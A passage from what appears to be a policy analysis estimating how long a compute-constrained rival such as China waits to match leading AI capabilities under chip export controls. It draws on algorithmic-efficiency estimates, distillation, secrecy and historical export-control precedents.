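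t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Chip controls are meant to keep a rival's compute growth well below that rate. They may not succeed, because Huawei's production target for 2026 was three times the most that American officials thought it could make in 2025.

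| Leader's compute compared with the rival's | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait if the rival's compute stays constant | Wait if it grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 10 times | 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 times | 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 100 times | 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

As with the frontier lag, controls account for only part of each wait. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the leader's compute under the controls and would have had a third without them. If their compute stays constant and compute requirements fall sixfold a year, they wait 15 months instead of 7, so the controls have delayed them by 8 months.

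### How fast the requirement falls

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Any single test soon becomes too easy to separate good models from better ones, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by this factor:

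e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. Estimates made from each family separately range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, allowing for statistical error. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, their central estimate rose to a ninefold improvement.

Older estimates of the rate of decline are lower. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, an earlier paper by Ho and others estimated that the compute needed fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That paper covered only improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not in the training that follows.

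The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gives a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each level on an index of test scores. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or 60-fold by a weighted average. This measure is more relevant to a rival because it shows how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability.

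| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, citing earlier work | image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho and others (2024) | pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | combined test scores, leading models | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | combined test scores, most efficient models | 9 times | 1.0 years |
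| MIRI, median | cheapest model at each score | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | cheapest model at each score | 60 times | 7 months |

The MIRI figures are probably too high. The full version of the post shows rates from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year depending on the score level, and one commenter called the method unreliable for that reason. Developers also train newer models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the same commenter thought threefold was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in the following year. The author forecast a twentyfold fall, with a wide margin of error. If compute requirements fall 6 to 13 times a year, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have to wait 11 to 15 months.

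The rate may have risen since then. In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. More compute could explain some of this acceleration, and tests of finished models show no equivalent acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Even if the rate had doubled from 6 to 12, the wait at R = 10 would shorten only from 15 months to 11.

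Pretraining results also miss much of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that they exclude reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding success. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability.

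### How many chips a leading model needs

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Belfield had projected that the largest training runs would grow about 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4, which would have put them at roughly 10²⁷ calculations by then.

A training run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 33,000 H200s for 90 days, assuming each chip works at 40 percent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could do about 18 such runs at once. China's shortage therefore affects how many models a company can train, test and run more than whether it can train one strong model.

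In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for proposed agreements to monitor large clusters of chips, because dangerous models might soon need only clusters too small to monitor. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is fair, but if compute requirements fall sixfold a year, training the equivalent of a model that used ten times as much would take only 10²⁶ calculations about 15 months later.

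### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but many do not. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent in small training runs but cuts compute fourfold in very large ones. The transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, is a real example. Its advantage over the older design it replaced kept growing with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A rival training smaller models would gain less from such methods. If new methods cut its compute needs threefold a year instead of sixfold, it would wait 2.1 years instead of 1.3.

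Past rates of improvement may overstate future ones because they include a one-time gain. In 2022 developers corrected a widespread mistake in how they balanced a model's size against the amount of text it was trained on.

Rivals may also learn of new methods late. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing even the company's pretraining results gave competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If a rival with constant compute learns each method six months late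 and finds none of its own, its wait grows by six months.

That extra time comes from the AI companies' secrecy, not from chip controls. Four governments kept centrifuge research secret for about fifteen years, until Khan copied the designs. AI companies will probably struggle to keep their secrets that long, because those secrets are ideas that employees can take to a new job.

Chip controls slow a rival's own research, because researchers need compute to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models better methods as partly a product of spending on compute, so a compute shortage also slows improvement in methods. The size of this effect is uncertain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less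 compute than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full size, and a developer needs far more chips to find out which. A rival with few chips can therefore still invent methods, but it will waste more of its large training runs on those that don't work.

### Distillation

A rival can also shorten the wait by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The sixfold rate does not include this saving because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models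 to build competing ones. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the chip controls. Distillation helps a rival follow more closely, but it is unlikely to put the rival ahead because it needs a stronger model to copy.

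### Catching up with a model and catching up with the leader

Better methods help the leader too. Pilz and colleagues describe how cheaper training lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and lets each developer reach a higher level with the same money (the "performance effect"). A capability that only one company has today will therefore spread, but the companies that spend most on compute will keep finding new ones first.

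Gupta and colleagues list the techniques that helped Tencent train a strong model on weaker chips, including 16-bit arithmetic, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster than 32-bit arithmetic. American companies used the same techniques on better chips, so the techniques could partly offset Tencent's weaker hardware but not narrow its gap with those companies.

The formula can show how far behind the rival stays. Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute in 2026, the leader's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and compute requirements fall sixfold a year.

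| Year the leader trains a new model | Rival's wait to match it if its compute grows as fast as the leader's | Rival's wait if its compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 2027 | 9 months | 23 months |
| 2028 | 9 months | 31 months |

If the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's, the frontier lag stays at nine months. That is close to the seven months Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, though this may be a coincidence, because nobody knows the true value of R. If the rival's compute stays constant, each year's models take eight months longer to match than the previous year's. In both cases the rival matches the leader's 2026 model within 15 months and is still behind in 2028. If the leader's training runs grow more slowly than assumed here, as they might based on Kaplan's figures, the lag in the last column also grows more slowly.

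Which of these numbers matters depends on what the controls are for. If the United States wants to stop China's military from having a model that can find flaws in American software, it gains only the delay before China reaches that capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should use this time for defence, for example by finding and fixing flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage. If the United States mainly wants its companies to stay ahead in commerce or war, the continuing lag matters, because even a small lead in performance can bring large rewards in a direct contest. The lead matters less for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done almost perfectly for two decades.

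A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can run only about a tenth as many copies of a model, even after it catches up in training. Many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they need more compute for each use. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A measure based only on training would therefore understate the effect of chip controls.

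### When better technology overtakes a control

The centrifuge is a partial precedent for falling compute requirements. Diffusion plants used roughly fifty times as much electricity per SWU as modern centrifuges do, and once centrifuges worked, controls on diffusion equipment lost much of their value. Enrichment went through that change once, over decades. If AI developers' compute needs fall sixfold a year, they fall fiftyfold in about two years and two months. Supplier governments could also respond to the centrifuge by controlling its parts, but a better training method has no physical parts to control.

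Computer export controls in the early 1990s are a closer parallel. An appendix to the 1994 Office of Technology Assessment study describes how the United States tried to keep its limits up to date. The government required a licence for most exports of computers above 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the limit to 194 MTOPS, which the Commerce Department expected to free about $30 billion of exports a year from licensing. By the end of March 1994 the limit for the countries that CoCom had targeted was 1,000 MTOPS, eighty times the original.

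Officials had little choice but to raise the limit, because companies in Brazil, China, India and four other places outside CoCom were already selling computers above the old one, and buyers could link ordinary machines together to exceed almost any limit. Washington could not persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to put even supercomputers on its dual-use list. Raising the limit did little harm to nuclear policy, because American, Soviet and Chinese designers had built their bombs with much weaker computers. AI developers depend on compute far more than bomb designers did.

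Falling compute requirements put today's regulators in a harder position than officials in 1994. To keep blocking a particular capability, regulators have to lower the limit as methods improve. Meanwhile, chips above the limit become more common and sellers want it raised. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from about 760 H200s. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train a leading Chinese model released in September 2025. A customer renting just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, again assuming 40 percent of rated speed. If compute requirements fell sixfold each year, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 127 H200s after one year and 21 after two to keep blocking the same capability. Twenty-one H200s fit in three servers, which many ordinary businesses could use.

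### Whether governments can act within the wait

For the range of compute gaps that Lin described, a rival waits roughly one to three years for a given capability, or less if its compute grows quickly. Nuclear suppliers rarely moved that fast. Britain took eight months to control its own inverter exports in 1978, but the suppliers took fourteen years to agree on a list that covered inverters. The first trigger list took three years of meetings, and the NSG's first guidelines came four years after India's nuclear test.

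The United States writes the chip rules alone, but it still needed two years to deal with rented chips, which Gupta and colleagues had described in November 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it fell 36-fold during those two years.
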